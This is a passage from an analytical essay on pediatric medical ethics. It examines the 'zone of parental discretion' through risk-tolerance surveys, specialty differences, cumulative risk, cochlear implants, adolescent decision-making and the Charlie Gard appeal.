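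Nair and colleagues acknowledge their survey's limits. The respondents were all in the United States and included a relatively high proportion of women and educated people. They took the role of doctors in an invented case, and actual doctors or parents of sick children might have answered differently. The survey did not ask respondents to explain their choices. A survey can measure only what people are willing to tolerate, and Nair and colleagues accept that the public may be wrong. They use the results to test ethical theories, much as a philosopher uses intuitions about cases.

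The 5-point limit is far higher than most risks parents ordinarily impose. Nair and colleagues put the risk of dying on the road at about 1 in 10,000 a year, which makes the limit 500 times as large. They also calculate that if courts overruled parents whenever a choice added at least 5 points to a child's risk of death, they would overrule at most 20 sets of parents for each death prevented. That number could rise to 100 with a 1-point limit, and to 10,000 with a limit equal to the yearly risk of dying on the road. Nair and colleagues do not choose between these limits.

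### A table of tolerable risks

A death and an ear infection obviously call for different limits, so Nair and colleagues extrapolated from the survey to less serious harms.

| Severity of harm | What it includes | Example | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Death, long-term disability | Refusing a newborn's vitamin K injection | Under 5% |
| Medium | A painful procedure, more surgery, a short illness | Choosing an incomplete repair of a broken leg, because the complete repair requires a blood transfusion | Under 15% |
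| Small | A somewhat painful procedure, a slightly longer illness | Refusing antibiotics for an ear infection | Under 50% |
| Trivial | Very brief pain | Ear piercing | Up to 100% |

Nair and colleagues apply these limits to a realistic version of the surfactant case. The standard drug comes from pigs, and the baby's Muslim parents ask for one that comes from cattle. In the trial data the paper cites, mortality was 6.4% with the pig drug and 10.9% with the cattle drug. (The paper calls these figures risk reductions, but its conclusion follows only if the figures are death rates.) Using the cattle drug would therefore add 4.5 percentage points to the baby's risk of death, just under the limit. It also costs $493 more, just under the $500 they allow. They conclude that doctors should arguably agree to the request, provided that the parents are competent and have an acceptable reason.

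Both margins are so narrow that a small revision to either estimate would reverse the answer. The 4.5-point difference is also harder to accept when expressed as a number of babies. Among 1,000 babies, a hospital would expect 64 to die with the pig drug and 109 with the cattle drug. An extra 45 deaths is a lot to tolerate for the sake of parents' wishes when each baby could instead receive a different version of the same treatment.

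The parents' request might seem more tolerable if it spared the baby something. Refusing chemotherapy, for example, has some benefit for a child even if it shortens her life, because the treatment can make her very sick for months. Nothing in the example suggests that the pig-derived drug is harder on a baby than the cattle-derived one. Overriding the parents would also be relatively easy, because the treatment is short and does not require their help at home. The limits in the table are the same whether preventing the harm takes one dose or two years of treatment, but Gillam's fourth and fifth questions at least require clinicians to consider how overriding the parents would affect the child.

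A more basic problem is the relationship between the rows. The usual way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Nair and colleagues call this approach promising and present the table as an application of it. If every limit marks the same expected harm, then a 5% chance of death is as bad as a 50% chance of a slightly longer ear infection:

0.05 × (badness of death) = 0.50 × (badness of a longer ear infection)

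Death would then be only three times as bad as an extra operation, ten times as bad as a slightly longer ear infection, and 20 times as bad as having one's ears pierced. These ratios are implausible, so the table cannot be based on expected harm alone.

Changing one of the limits to fit the rule does not help much. Suppose that parents may run a 50% risk of a longer ear infection and that death is 10,000 times as bad, though that figure still seems too low. The limit for death would have to fall to 0.005%, half the yearly risk of dying on the road. If we instead keep the 5% limit for death, parents could impose any harm less than a twentieth as bad as death, even if it was certain. They could choose a treatment that was sure to lead to another operation, and the limits of 15% and 50% would no longer apply.

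The table is easier to defend as a set of separate judgments. Parents rarely have a good reason to refuse a drug that would probably spare their child several days of earache, so a limit on small harms may reflect what parents owe their children, as in Taylor's theory. But that limit is stricter than Gillam's zone, in which a slightly longer ear infection is tolerable no matter how likely it is. The table's limit for death, on the other hand, is more lenient than Diekema would accept if a risk of a few percentage points is enough to justify intervention in Taige Mueller's case.

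Judging choices by expected harm also causes a problem for the zone. Suppose that, on the imaginary 100-point scale, a child would score 80 if she had the recommended treatment and lived, death scores zero, and a 30-point loss is significant. Her parents could then raise her risk of death by 37 percentage points without the expected loss reaching 30. To put a 5-percentage-point increase outside the zone, clinicians would have to treat a loss of only 4 points as significant. But then a choice of school or diet that was certain to lower a child's score by 4 points would also fall outside, and the zone is supposed to protect second-best choices like these.

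Clinicians therefore have to give a small chance of death more weight than its expected loss alone would justify. That seems reasonable, since a child who dies cannot recover or be compensated, while a child at a mediocre school has other chances. The extra weight must have a limit, because otherwise it would rule out even the small risk of death Diekema accepts when he takes his children along on a drive to get coffee.

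### Where clinicians draw the line

Clinicians have had to set limits without an agreed theory, and their limits vary by specialty. For those who treat childhood cancer, the chance of a cure matters most. In *Family Refusal of Chemotherapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients* (2015), Nassin and colleagues asked 957 oncology nurses and physicians when they would support a family's refusal of chemotherapy. Only 2% said always, and 11% said never. For 31% it depended on the cure rate alone, and for 56% on the cure rate and the child's age. Fewer than 20% would support a refusal when the chance of a cure was above about a third. Below that, 53% to 78% would, and support was highest for older patients.

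The question of how much risk the zone allows may come up more often. Benedetti, Hammack-Aviran and colleagues (2023), in *Landscape of pediatric cancer treatment refusal and abandonment in the US*, interviewed 30 oncologists who had cared for a child whose curative treatment was refused or abandoned. Most expected such cases to increase because of misinformation, especially online.

If Nassin's respondents are typical, few oncology staff would have supported Colin Newmark's parents, who refused chemotherapy that had about a 40% chance of curing his lymphoma. Colin was three, and his oncologist expected him to die within six to eight months without treatment. A lower court gave custody to the state so that treatment could begin. His parents appealed, and the state's highest court returned Colin to them the day it heard the case.

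In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), the Supreme Court of Delaware said the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that intervention was necessary. The judges considered how much the treatment would improve Colin's chances and what it would do to him. Courts had readily ordered blood transfusions, which the judges called "relatively innocuous" compared with the danger of going without. In one such case, a transfusion offered a better than 50% chance of saving the patient's life, and in another it was 90% effective. Colin's chemotherapy was riskier and less likely to work. The judges acknowledged that courts in Ohio and Tennessee had found parents neglectful for refusing chemotherapy in life-threatening cases, but faulted the lower court for following those decisions without weighing the family's interests.

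The refusal added 40 points to Colin's risk of death, at least eight times as much as Nair and colleagues would allow. The judges tolerated this risk partly because Delaware law then had an exemption for parents who relied on prayer under the tenets of a recognized church. The judges suspected this exemption was unconstitutional, but neither side had challenged it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how much risk a court would accept from parents without a religious objection. Other American doctors have obtained custody orders for cancer treatment when the reported mortality was 40% to 50%, so a child with only slightly better odds than Colin's might have received chemotherapy.

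Heart specialists want much better odds before they will go to court. For *Pediatric Cardiology Specialist's Opinions Toward the Acceptability of Comfort Care*, Swanson, Patel and colleagues (2020) surveyed 126 pediatric cardiologists and nine cardiac surgeons at four children's hospitals (77% response rate). More than 70% would seek a court order if parents refused surgery for any of six defects, including a hole between the heart's lower chambers and transposition of the great arteries, in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched. Fewer than 5% of children die from surgery for these defects. The doctors were less likely to go to court over riskier operations, such as those for children with only one working pumping chamber, or over any heart defect in a child with trisomy 13 or 18, chromosomal conditions that usually cause severe disability and early death.

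Baby P has hypoplastic left heart syndrome, a single-chamber heart defect. His parents' refusal is outside the zone by the Melbourne comparison, but many heart specialists might not fight it. They may think the harm test is too strict, or that several major operations make the chance less valuable than it sounds. They may also doubt that a court would back them.

Neonatologists, who treat premature babies, seem to insist on treatment at much lower odds of survival than cardiologists do. Their threshold appears to be 25% to 50%, while most cardiologists would not take legal action unless they expected more than 90% of patients to survive surgery. If a condition is fatal without treatment, refusing treatment that would save 85% of patients adds 85 percentage points to a child's risk of death. A cardiologist might tolerate that refusal, while a neonatologist might overrule parents whose refusal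 added only 50 points.

### Medicine or habit

Some of this difference has medical explanations. The 90% may overstate a heart patient's prospects, because a child who survives the operation may still die in childhood, and a child with one pumping chamber faces more surgery and perhaps lasting illness. Intensive care for a premature baby is grueling, but many babies who survive it go home with no significant disability. Doctors can also start intensive care and stop if the baby does badly, whereas a surgeon can't stop partway through an operation. A premature baby may need help breathing within minutes, which leaves no time for a judge to hear the parents' case.

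The figures are also not strictly comparable. Nassin and colleagues asked whether staff would support a refusal, while Swanson and colleagues asked about legal action. A nurse who would not support a refusal might still not want legal action. Even within neonatology, practice varies a good deal. Nearly all the Australian neonatologists in the survey that Wilkinson cites would withhold resuscitation at 24 weeks if parents asked, although most babies who entered intensive care at that age survived. These doctors therefore did not insist on treatment whenever survival exceeded 50%.

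Still, medical differences probably do not explain the whole gap between the specialties. A fair test would present all three with the same hypothetical child, who will die without treatment, has a 70% chance of surviving with it, and faces the same burdens and later health whatever the disease. If cardiologists let her parents refuse and neonatologists went to court, only professional custom or a difference in values could explain the disagreement. These surveys did not include such a case, so they do not establish how much of the gap is inconsistency. But parents and children have a right to expect an explanation, because the specialty that usually treats a disease is not a relevant difference under Diekema's impartiality conditions.

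Swanson and colleagues suggest that if a survey shows experts are divided over a condition, it should be treated as part of a "gray zone" in which the parents decide. This rule is easy to apply, and when specialists disagree, it is hard for any one of them to be sure that a refusal is bad enough to override. But the rule makes the parents' freedom depend on what a profession is used to. If cardiologists were too ready to accept refusals, a survey of cardiologists would wrongly put the condition in the gray zone. Asking doctors from several specialties, and some parents of surviving children, might catch the mistake.

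Bioethics Today's *Best Interest, Harm, God's Will, Parental Discretion, or Utility* argues that people in these disputes generally agree on the principles but disagree about how to apply them, including where to draw the zone's boundaries. The surveys partly support this. Cancer and heart specialists both become more tolerant of refusal as the outlook worsens, but they become tolerant at different points.

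### Small risks that add up

Parents of a child with a chronic illness or a severe disability make dozens of medical decisions, and a risk that is tolerable in a single refusal can become intolerable when repeated. If each refusal carries an independent risk *p* of killing the child, the chance that she dies over *n* refusals is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Risk of death from each refusal | After 5 refusals | After 10 | After 20 |
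|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 4% | 18.5% | 33.5% | 55.8% |

A 4% risk is within the limit that Nair and colleagues propose. Parents who took it 17 times would be more likely than not to lose their child, even though the table allows each choice. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they seldom are, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A chest infection is more dangerous to a child who is already undernourished, which raises the combined risk. But if two refused treatments would have protected her against the same danger, the second refusal adds less risk.

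If clinicians add up the risks of successive refusals, they have to decide when to stop the parents. Suppose the limit is a 5% total risk of death and each refusal carries a 1% risk. The first five refusals are inside the zone and the sixth is outside, although it is no more dangerous than the first. That seems arbitrary. It also miscounts the risk, because a child who has survived the first five refusals faces a 1% chance of death from the sixth, not 6%. Clinicians should therefore add up only the risks still to come. If parents plan to refuse the same treatment every month for the next year, clinicians can judge the plan at the start as a single decision with a risk of about 11%. They can do the same when parents refuse every childhood vaccine on principle.

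Clinicians do have to count earlier harm if it lasts. If each missed month of physiotherapy permanently reduces a boy's movement a little, a later refusal may leave him unable to stand.

*What's in It for the Kid?* also raises the worry that each tolerated decision might gradually change what the family and the clinical team regard as acceptable risk and even as optimal care. Antolovich and colleagues, who work with severely disabled children at the same Melbourne hospital as Gillam, put this as a question and offer no data on how often it happens. For example, a girl might score 90 with everything her doctors recommend and lose 5 points with each of six refusals. If her doctors compare each choice only with the previous month's care, they will never see a loss of more than 5 points, even though the sixth refusal leaves her 30 points worse off than the care they first recommended would have.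 On the scale used here, a 30-point loss is significant harm.

Doctors sometimes have good reason to lower their aims for a child, because her illness has progressed or a treatment has proved harder on her than they expected. The danger is that they will do so just because they are tired of arguing with her parents. Antolovich and colleagues recommend reconsidering at each decision what the child herself stands to gain. A team could also write down at the start what it would recommend if the parents agreed to everything, and revise that plan only when the child's condition or the medical evidence changes.

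## Requests for treatment, objecting clinicians and the child's own wishes

Most of these risks came from parents refusing treatment. Parents also request treatment that doctors think is second best, and then a clinician has to give treatment rather than withhold it. The Melbourne team meant the zone to cover both refusals and requests. Even Gillam's standard example, the ventilated child, involves a request, since the parents want the hospital to continue treatment.

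In her Pediatric Ethics Podcast interview, Gillam described parents who wanted a surgeon to amputate their child's leg, although it might have been saved. They thought the child would be better off with a prosthesis than going through all the attempts at reconstruction. Reconstruction could mean years of operations and a leg that never works well, so amputation was less obviously harmful than it sounds. The decision seemed to Gillam to be within the zone, but the surgeon, who would have to perform the amputation, thought it was wrong.

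### What a place in the zone entitles parents to

If the amputation is in the zone, the arguments for parental discretion support only the conclusion that nobody should stop the parents from getting it, not that this surgeon must perform it or that the public must pay for it. They are reasons for outsiders to stay out of a family's decisions, and a surgeon who declines to operate is not intruding on family life. A competent adult can refuse an operation that her surgeon recommends, but she can't make him perform one that he thinks is wrong. Parents have less authority over their child's body than adults have over their own, so it would be odd if parents had more authority over surgeons than adult patients do.

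A surgeon who objects to amputating needs a stronger reason than that reconstruction is the better option. Every request in the zone is for something the doctors consider less than the best, so if that were enough to justify refusing, parents could get only what the doctors recommended. A surgeon who is equally good at two operations has little reason to refuse the one the parents prefer if it is very likely to work. He has more reason to refuse an amputation, because the loss is permanent and he would inflict it himself. Gillam treats the clinician's integrity as a separate consideration from harm to the child, but she doesn't say how much it should count.

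If another surgeon is willing to amputate, the hospital should usually arrange the handover. If every surgeon refuses, amputation may be worse for the child than it first appeared, although the refusals may also reflect a habit shared across the specialty. The case is harder if leaving the leg untreated is unsafe. The parents may still refuse reconstruction if that refusal falls within the zone, which leaves amputation as the only treatment. A surgeon who declines to amputate without finding another who will would in effect be forcing reconstruction on them.

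The public does not seem to hold all requests to a stricter standard than refusals. In the survey by Nair and colleagues, respondents were more willing to accept a refusal of the lung drug than a poor substitute for it. But they gave an average score of 5 out of 7 to parents who wanted to prolong treatment that doctors considered futile, and only a little over 4 to parents who refused a transfusion for a severely anemic child. Perhaps they thought that futile treatment would harm a dying child less than going without blood would harm an anemic child.

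Professional guidance is firm only in extreme cases. In a report for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Deena Levine and colleagues hold that physicians should not offer illegal or physiologically futile interventions, whatever parents request (summarized in HealthDay's *AAP Guidelines Address Parental Requests for Nonbeneficial Treatments*). A treatment is physiologically futile if it cannot have its intended effect on the body. Neither the amputation nor a ventilator that keeps an unconscious child alive is futile in this sense.

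Untested drugs are a bigger problem for the harm test. Gillam's hospital now routinely sequences the genes of some childhood cancers, and the results suggest drugs untried for the disease. The child is going to die anyway and there is little evidence that the drug would hurt her, so the parents' request may well be in the zone. But the evidence is missing only because nobody has studied the drug. If doctors give parents the benefit of that uncertainty when they request a drug, the child is treated on a guess, whereas doing so when they refuse one only leaves her untreated. Doctors can reasonably want some sign that the drug might work before giving it, and they should consider what side effects would do to her last weeks.

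Whether the public must pay for a treatment is a question about fairness to other patients. Gillam thinks that when resources are truly scarce, fair allocation overrides both the parents' decision and the child's best interests. A child who would benefit from an intensive care bed, and whose parents want it, may have to go without. In her experience this is very rare, and she can't think of a case in which her service explicitly advised that keeping a child in intensive care would be a poor use of resources. Keeping questions about resources separate from questions about the child's interests also helps doctors be honest. If they need the bed for someone else, they should say so rather than claim that the ventilator is harming the child.

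A shortage of money is usually less visible than a shortage of beds. Nair and colleagues asked respondents about substitutes that worked as well as a $400 drug but cost more. They put the majority's limit at an extra $100 to $500, and two-thirds of respondents opposed an extra $1 million. A $500 limit would rule out many substitutes, because a slightly less effective drug can lengthen a hospital stay. Nair and colleagues would let parents pay the extra cost if the treatment is no more harmful, but they admit that this conflicts with the egalitarian policies of Britain's National Health Service. It would also give rich parents more discretion than poor ones.

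### The child who would be shorter

Some disputes involve both a refusal and a request. Gillam mentioned Jehovah's Witness parents who preferred drugs to transfusions for their child, who had a form of anemia. The drugs could manage it, but less well than transfusions, and they would reduce the height of the child's spine.

The drugs would also keep the child alive, so under Diekema's conditions the case depends on whether the lost height is a serious harm. Gillam did not say how much height the child would lose or how the case should be decided. Losing two centimeters would hardly be a significant setback, but losing enough to restrict the child's breathing or movement would be. Transfusions would then probably be worth imposing even if the parents believed that they endangered the child's salvation.

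The doctor's integrity is less of an obstacle here than in the amputation case, because he would be prescribing a treatment that works, though not the one he prefers. The permanent loss of height is more troubling, since the child may grow up to reject the parents' religion and will still be shorter because of it.

### Cochlear implants

Permanence is also the main difficulty with cochlear implants. They bypass damaged cells and send signals along the auditory nerve, which lets many profoundly deaf children learn to understand speech. Some Deaf people, who capitalize the word to mark a culture with its own language, do not consider deafness a disability and see the implant as an attempt to get rid of them. Bradfield (2021), in *Hearing Parents' Voices*, argues that implants are usually better for a deaf child but that parents may refuse them.

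Bradfield reports that ten years after surgery, children with cochlear implants hear and speak about as well as hearing children, and that 75% are in mainstream education by high school. Profoundly deaf people without implants have higher rates of unemployment, isolation and mental illness. The operation involves drilling into the skull, and its risks include infection, tinnitus and neurological damage. Savulescu has argued that withholding an implant is neglect, because deafness would be a disadvantage even in a society without prejudice. Bradfield replies that sign language, devices that turn speech into text, loving parents and the Deaf community can offset much of the disadvantage. He finds it unclear whether refusal is harmful enough to justify overriding the parents.

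His argument about the harm of overriding the parents is stronger. A court can order the surgery, but the child will then need years of device adjustments, therapy and practice, and the implant may fail if her parents are not committed to this. She could end up with neither spoken language nor sign language. Deaf parents might also feel estranged from a child who can hear. Bradfield concludes that forcing the implant could do more harm than going without it, so he places the refusal in the zone. Under the five questions, the refusal could instead fall outside the zone, but with good reason not to override it.

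A deaf child's risk of having no language depends on her parents. Deaf parents who sign at home will give their daughter a full language whether or not a cochlear implant works. But about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents. If they refuse the implant and do not learn to sign, their daughter may have no fluent language, which looks like significant harm by any definition. Clinicians therefore need to know what language the family will use before they can judge the refusal.

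The strongest objection to Bradfield is that going without an implant limits the child's future choices. Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate when they close off options the child would otherwise have as an adult. A girl with an implant can still learn to sign and join the Deaf community later, but if she grows up without one, she can't choose at 18 to have been raised with spoken language. Implants work best when placed before 18 months and less well after age three, so waiting for her consent would defeat the purpose. Davis, whom Bradfield quotes, contrasts deaf children with the children of the Amish and very Orthodox Jews, many of whom change their minds as adults and leave.

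Bradfield accepts that implants widen a child's future but argues that the narrower future without them is not bad enough to justify force. This is reasonable if only the child's well-being matters, because many Deaf adults live well. It does not fully answer the objection, since even a happy adult can complain that her parents made a choice that should have been hers.

But every upbringing closes some options, so an open future can't mean as many options as possible. A child who grows up mainly among hearing people, for example, loses the chance of a Deaf childhood. The right is more plausible if it protects only major options that the child could never recover. Spoken language is probably one of these. If so, refusing the implant is at or beyond the edge of the zone, and the best reason not to override the refusal is that a forced implant needs years of willing help.

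### Operations that could wait

When parents request treatment for a healthy child, the alternative is usually to wait, and the child may be able to decide later. *When Doctors and Parents Disagree* discusses a two-year-old boy whose parents wanted surgery to pin back his prominent ears in case other children teased him. The operation would hardly be a significant setback for him, so the harm test alone would allow it. But if his parents waited until he was eight, he would know whether anyone was teasing him and whether he minded.

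A genetic test can take away a child's choice without causing physical harm. In an example from *When Doctors and Parents Disagree*, the parents of a six-week-old with cystic fibrosis want to know whether their other children are carriers. Carriers do not have the disease, and the result will matter mainly when the siblings think about having children. Testing the siblings now would remove their chance to decide whether they want to know.

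The stakes are highest in genital surgery for differences of sex development, conditions in which a child's chromosomes, reproductive organs or genitals do not follow the usual male or female pattern. Some operations are needed for the child's health, for example to let urine drain, and clinicians can judge those like any other treatment. Others are meant to make the genitals look more typical. A baby who has this surgery may heal well and be content as an adult, but may instead grow up to wish that nobody had removed healthy tissue, or may not identify with the sex that the surgeon and parents had in mind.

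*Holistic management of DSD* warns that the traditional guidance on treating disorders of sex development (DSD) may restrict future life choices and pay too little respect to adolescents' growing autonomy. Gillam's hospital used to refer children with DSD for ethics review semi-routinely, particularly over proposed genital surgery. It has since agreed on guidelines with the specialist team and now holds ethics meetings only for particular kinds of cases.

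The harm test can take some account of this. An intact body is on the Melbourne list of interests, and clinicians could estimate how likely the child is to regret the operation as an adult. But a small chance of regret might not be *probable* significant harm, and the parents could then go ahead. It seems better for clinicians to delay irreversible procedures until the child can take part in the decision, unless waiting would itself do significant harm. Under this stricter rule, the ear surgery, the carrier tests and most genital surgery for appearance would wait, but cochlear implants would not, because waiting loses most of their benefit.

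Parents could object that waiting also harms their child, who will grow up looking different and can't have that childhood again. If they are right, the rule allows surgery, but they should have to give evidence of that harm. The usual presumption in their favor is less appropriate when their choice would permanently settle something the child could have decided later.

### When the child has a view

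None of the five questions is about what the child wants. Alderson considers this the zone's most surprising omission, because the book's cases include children as old as 17. One case involves a 13-year-old with life-limiting cancer who is distressed by painful physiotherapy, and another a 15-year-old girl whose mother requested cosmetic genital surgery for her. Alderson concludes that the zone treats children as property for adults to dispose of as they see fit. That is too harsh, since the zone doesn't allow parents to seriously harm their children, but she is right that clinicians often can't measure the harm without consulting the child.

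Between 1989 and 1991, Alderson interviewed 120 children aged 8 to 15 who were having major orthopedic surgery. An eight-year-old with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, firmly chose agonizing leg-lengthening surgery and chose it again at 15. Another short girl was just as firmly against treatment and spoke of her right to be accepted as she was. The same loss of height could be a serious setback for one of these girls and a minor one for the other, so the anemic child's doctors should find out what the child thinks about being shorter.

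The child's wishes also affect how much harm forced treatment would do. A 12-year-old in Alderson's study had a mental age of about six and needed operations on her curved spine. Her mother and surgeon could have imposed them, but they spent a year gently persuading her, and she then went through three operations with her mother's support. Because patients need anti-rejection drugs every day for life after a heart-lung transplant, one transplant unit would not force the operation on children from about the age of seven who refused it.

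A capable adolescent may have a claim to make the decision herself, not only to have her views help adults judge the harm. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, a mother went to court to stop doctors from giving her daughters contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent, and lost. Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide about treatment ends once a child under 16 fully understands what the doctor proposes, so on his view her decision replaces theirs. He was building on an earlier ruling in which Lord Denning described a parental right that dwindles from control to little more than advice, which sounds more gradual.

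English law has not settled on either. Yong (2025) finds three possible approaches in *Gillick* alone, based on the child's age, her capacity or her welfare. Lord Fraser, another of the judges, wanted the treatment to be in her best interests as well as within her understanding. In two later cases Lord Donaldson decided that consent from either a competent minor or her parents is enough for doctors to proceed. An adolescent can therefore accept treatment her parents refuse but can't block treatment they accept.

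Other standards give a child's views more weight as she matures. *The best interests of the child and the return of results* quotes a European convention under which a minor's opinion is "an increasingly determining factor." According to *Adolescent Medical Decisionmaking Rights*, U.S. law still lets parents speak for their minor children, but in practice doctors have begun to give adolescents more say. *Pediatric Decision Making*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, tells physicians and parents to respect a child's refusal unless immediate treatment is essential to save her life or prevent serious, irreversible harm.

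Alderson (2023), in *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children*, finds broad agreement in the literature that children can consent to major recommended treatment from about 12 but can't refuse it until adulthood. This looks inconsistent, since the same child is considered competent only if she agrees, but the harm threshold partly explains it. Doctors have judged the treatment they recommend to be good for her, so accepting it is unlikely to harm her, while refusing it may. But this justifies overruling only the refusals that would cause serious harm.

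Diekema, quoted in Relias Media's *Ethical Challenges in Assessing Adolescents’ Decision-Making Capacity*, thinks minors should not make decisions that their parents would not be allowed to make. He would therefore not accept a dangerous refusal of treatment just because the family agrees on it. He knows of several adolescents who went to court to refuse cancer treatment, and in every case their parents supported them.

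It seems best to give a capable adolescent the discretion her parents had, within the same limits. One of the book's cases is a 14-year-old with metastatic cancer who might have another round of chemotherapy with little hope of success. Suppose her parents want it, she does not, and neither choice would seriously harm her. If she were four, her parents would decide. At 14, if she understands what she is refusing, most of the reasons for letting her parents decide become reasons for letting her decide. She knows what the last round was like, she will bear the consequences, and the values at stake are her own. Her parents also have a great deal at stake, which is a reason to give them time to persuade her but not to treat her by force.

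If a child understands only part of the decision, her parents should keep the final say, but her opposition narrows their zone of discretion. Chemotherapy is worse for her if it frightens her and she physically resists it than if she takes it willingly, and it may be bad enough to count as significant harm. A 15-year-old who doesn't want cosmetic genital surgery can have it at 20 if she changes her mind, so her refusal should stand whatever her mother wants.

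### Parents who are still minors

The parent may also be an adolescent. In *Minority report*, Turnham, Binik and Wilkinson (2020) discuss M, a 15-year-old mother with a long-standing fear of needles. Her week-old son starts to have pauses in his breathing and shows signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. M agrees to an intravenous line and antibiotics, but she finds the process so distressing that she refuses a lumbar puncture, in which doctors take fluid from the spine to check for meningitis.

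The procedure is uncomfortable but low-risk. If it rules out meningitis, the baby can probably go home in three to five days. Without it, he will need at least two weeks of intravenous antibiotics in the hospital. M's mother, who lives with them, wants the doctors to go ahead. The baby's father has just turned 18 and has shown no interest in him.

Turnham and colleagues think the decision is M's. She has taken on the duties of a parent and needs the power to carry them out. She will also live with the consequences and may already have a close bond with her son. His grandmother shares some of the burden, but her main duty is to help M, and she would have no right to overrule a 25-year-old daughter who still lived at home. The father has given up his claim if he stayed away by choice.

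Turnham and colleagues argue that M should have the same zone of discretion as any other parent. It may seem reckless to let her make medical decisions for a baby when the law does not let her make all of her own, but they reply that the limits are the same in both cases. Adults overrule a mature minor who refuses treatment for herself when the refusal would do serious harm, and they overrule parents at the same threshold.

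This makes the limits look more alike than they are, because limits on minors protect them from their own immaturity, while limits on parents protect another person, the child. But the conclusion doesn't need that argument, because the zone depends on how a choice would affect the child. A longer hospital stay is no worse for a baby whose mother is 15 than for one whose mother is 30, so if an adult could refuse the lumbar puncture, M can too.

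Her age is more relevant to whether she is capable of deciding. Turnham and colleagues accept that doctors have reason to assess a minor's capacity more strictly, and that M's fear of needles might be a sign of immaturity. But doctors do not conclude that parents who refuse vaccines for their children because of discredited beliefs lack capacity, so calling M incapable because her reason is poor would be a double standard.

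They also consider a much graver decision, in which M's son has suffered severe brain damage from lack of oxygen at birth and the doctors advise withdrawing life support. A 15-year-old would find it very hard to imagine caring for a profoundly disabled child for decades, but many adults can't imagine it either, and doctors usually let them continue treatment. Turnham and colleagues would let M do the same. If she was too overwhelmed to decide, she would need time and support, as an adult would.

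In the lumbar puncture case, they want the staff to keep encouraging M to agree, since the test would be best for her son, and to respect her refusal if she persists. If he turned out not to have meningitis, he would have occupied a hospital bed for at least nine extra days because of her choice. If another sick baby needed that bed, fair allocation could be a reason to reconsider, but that reason would apply equally to a mother of any age.

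## Who decides that a choice is outside the zone

Even if M's doctors had thought her refusal was outside the zone, that alone would not have entitled them to perform the lumbar puncture, because the zone is an ethical tool with no legal force. Diekema explains in slides for Grand Valley State University that American clinicians can't treat a child without a parent's permission unless the state authorizes it. They rely mainly on communication and persuasion, and if these fail, they can only ask the state to intervene. English law is similar. Archard and colleagues explain that doctors may treat a child without consent to save her life, but if her parents still object, the doctors will go to court once she is stable.

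When parents request a treatment rather than refuse one, clinicians can decline to provide it. If a surgeon thinks a requested amputation would seriously harm a child, for example, the parents have to find another surgeon. In disputes over both requests and refusals, clinicians are the first to apply the zone, sometimes with advice from an ethics committee. A court or child protection agency usually gets involved only if neither side backs down.

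### The professionals' first judgment

Pickering raises the worry that health professionals or ethics committees in effect set the zone's borders, which would make the tool paternalistic. When parents and doctors disagree about what would harm a child, the doctors or a committee of their colleagues may decide who is right. Families at Gillam's hospital can't request an ethics consultation. English judges have criticized hospital ethics committees for not involving families enough. In a case from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, Ms Justice Russell called consulting families good practice.

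Parents can't be the only judges of harm, or none of their choices could fall outside the zone. A better answer to Pickering is that clinicians make only the first judgment, and parents who reject it can keep objecting until the hospital goes to court. But many parents will give in before then because they are exhausted or can't afford a lawyer. Archard and colleagues report that since August 2023, parents in England have been able to get legal aid when a hospital applies to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but this doesn't help parents who give in before the hospital applies.

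The first judgment therefore needs to be careful. Winters, in *When Parents Refuse* (2018), argues that the harm principle and the zone are hard to apply to complex, uncertain cases without more concrete steps. She proposes a three-part tool. Clinicians first identify the kind of disagreement, then go through checklists of the key elements of the harm principle and the zone, and finally use a "think list" of specific questions to help them apply both.

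The first part could prevent a lot of wasted argument. A committee that mistook the dispute over Jaylen's diet for a pure clash of values, for example, might never ask for the evidence. Checklists also make it harder to forget the harm of overriding the parents. But two committees using the same checklist could still give different weight to a child's pain or her life at home, and if only professionals fill it in, Pickering's worry remains.

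Clinicians could also check whether they have contributed to the dispute. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Medical neglect* lists parents' refusals alongside professionals' failings, such as not considering all the options or not understanding what is influencing the family. A parent who seems to be refusing necessary treatment may be refusing only the one form of it that clinicians have offered.

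American professional guidance has moved toward a harm test, which English courts have refused to adopt. Navin and Wasserman's *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment* reports that two 2016 documents from the American Academy of Pediatrics suggest that pediatricians may override parental requests only when they cross a harm threshold.

### The Charlie Gard case

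An English court may overrule parents based on the child's best interests alone, even if their choice is reasonable. In *Re T* (1997), Lady Justice Butler-Sloss quoted an earlier ruling that the court "may overrule the decision of a reasonable parent." But in *Re T* itself, the Court of Appeal let a mother refuse a liver transplant that doctors thought would save her son's life.

Charlie Gard's parents tried to limit this power in 2017. Charlie had a rare genetic disease that deprived his cells of energy. He was deaf and severely brain damaged, had frequent seizures, and could not breathe unaided or move his arms and legs. His parents agreed that his life was not worth sustaining as it was, but hoped that nucleoside therapy in the United States might improve it. *Alternative treatment for seriously ill child not in his best interests* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) reports that the therapy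 had helped some patients with a different form of the disease, but nobody had tested it for Charlie's condition in clinical trials or in animals.

Great Ormond Street had been willing to try the therapy until Charlie had a series of seizures. His doctors then thought his brain damage had made any treatment futile, and the hospital asked the High Court for permission to withdraw ventilation. Mr Justice Francis agreed that the therapy would only prolong Charlie's suffering.

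On appeal, the parents' lawyers argued that the judge had used the wrong test. Auckland and Goold (2018), in *Defining the limits of parental authority*, explain that the lawyers divided treatment disputes into two categories:

- In Category 1, the court has to decide because the parties are stuck. For example, parents want a treatment that no doctor will give, and they can't force anyone to give it. The judge should then do what is best for the child.
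- In Category 2, another doctor is willing to treat the child, so nothing stands in the parents' way unless the court puts it there. The lawyers argued that the court needs a reason to interfere, and that best interests can't be the reason because it would expose every parental decision to review.

For Category 2, they proposed the significant harm test that local authorities must meet to take a child into care. If they had won, English law would have included something close to Gillam's zone for any treatment that another doctor was willing to provide.

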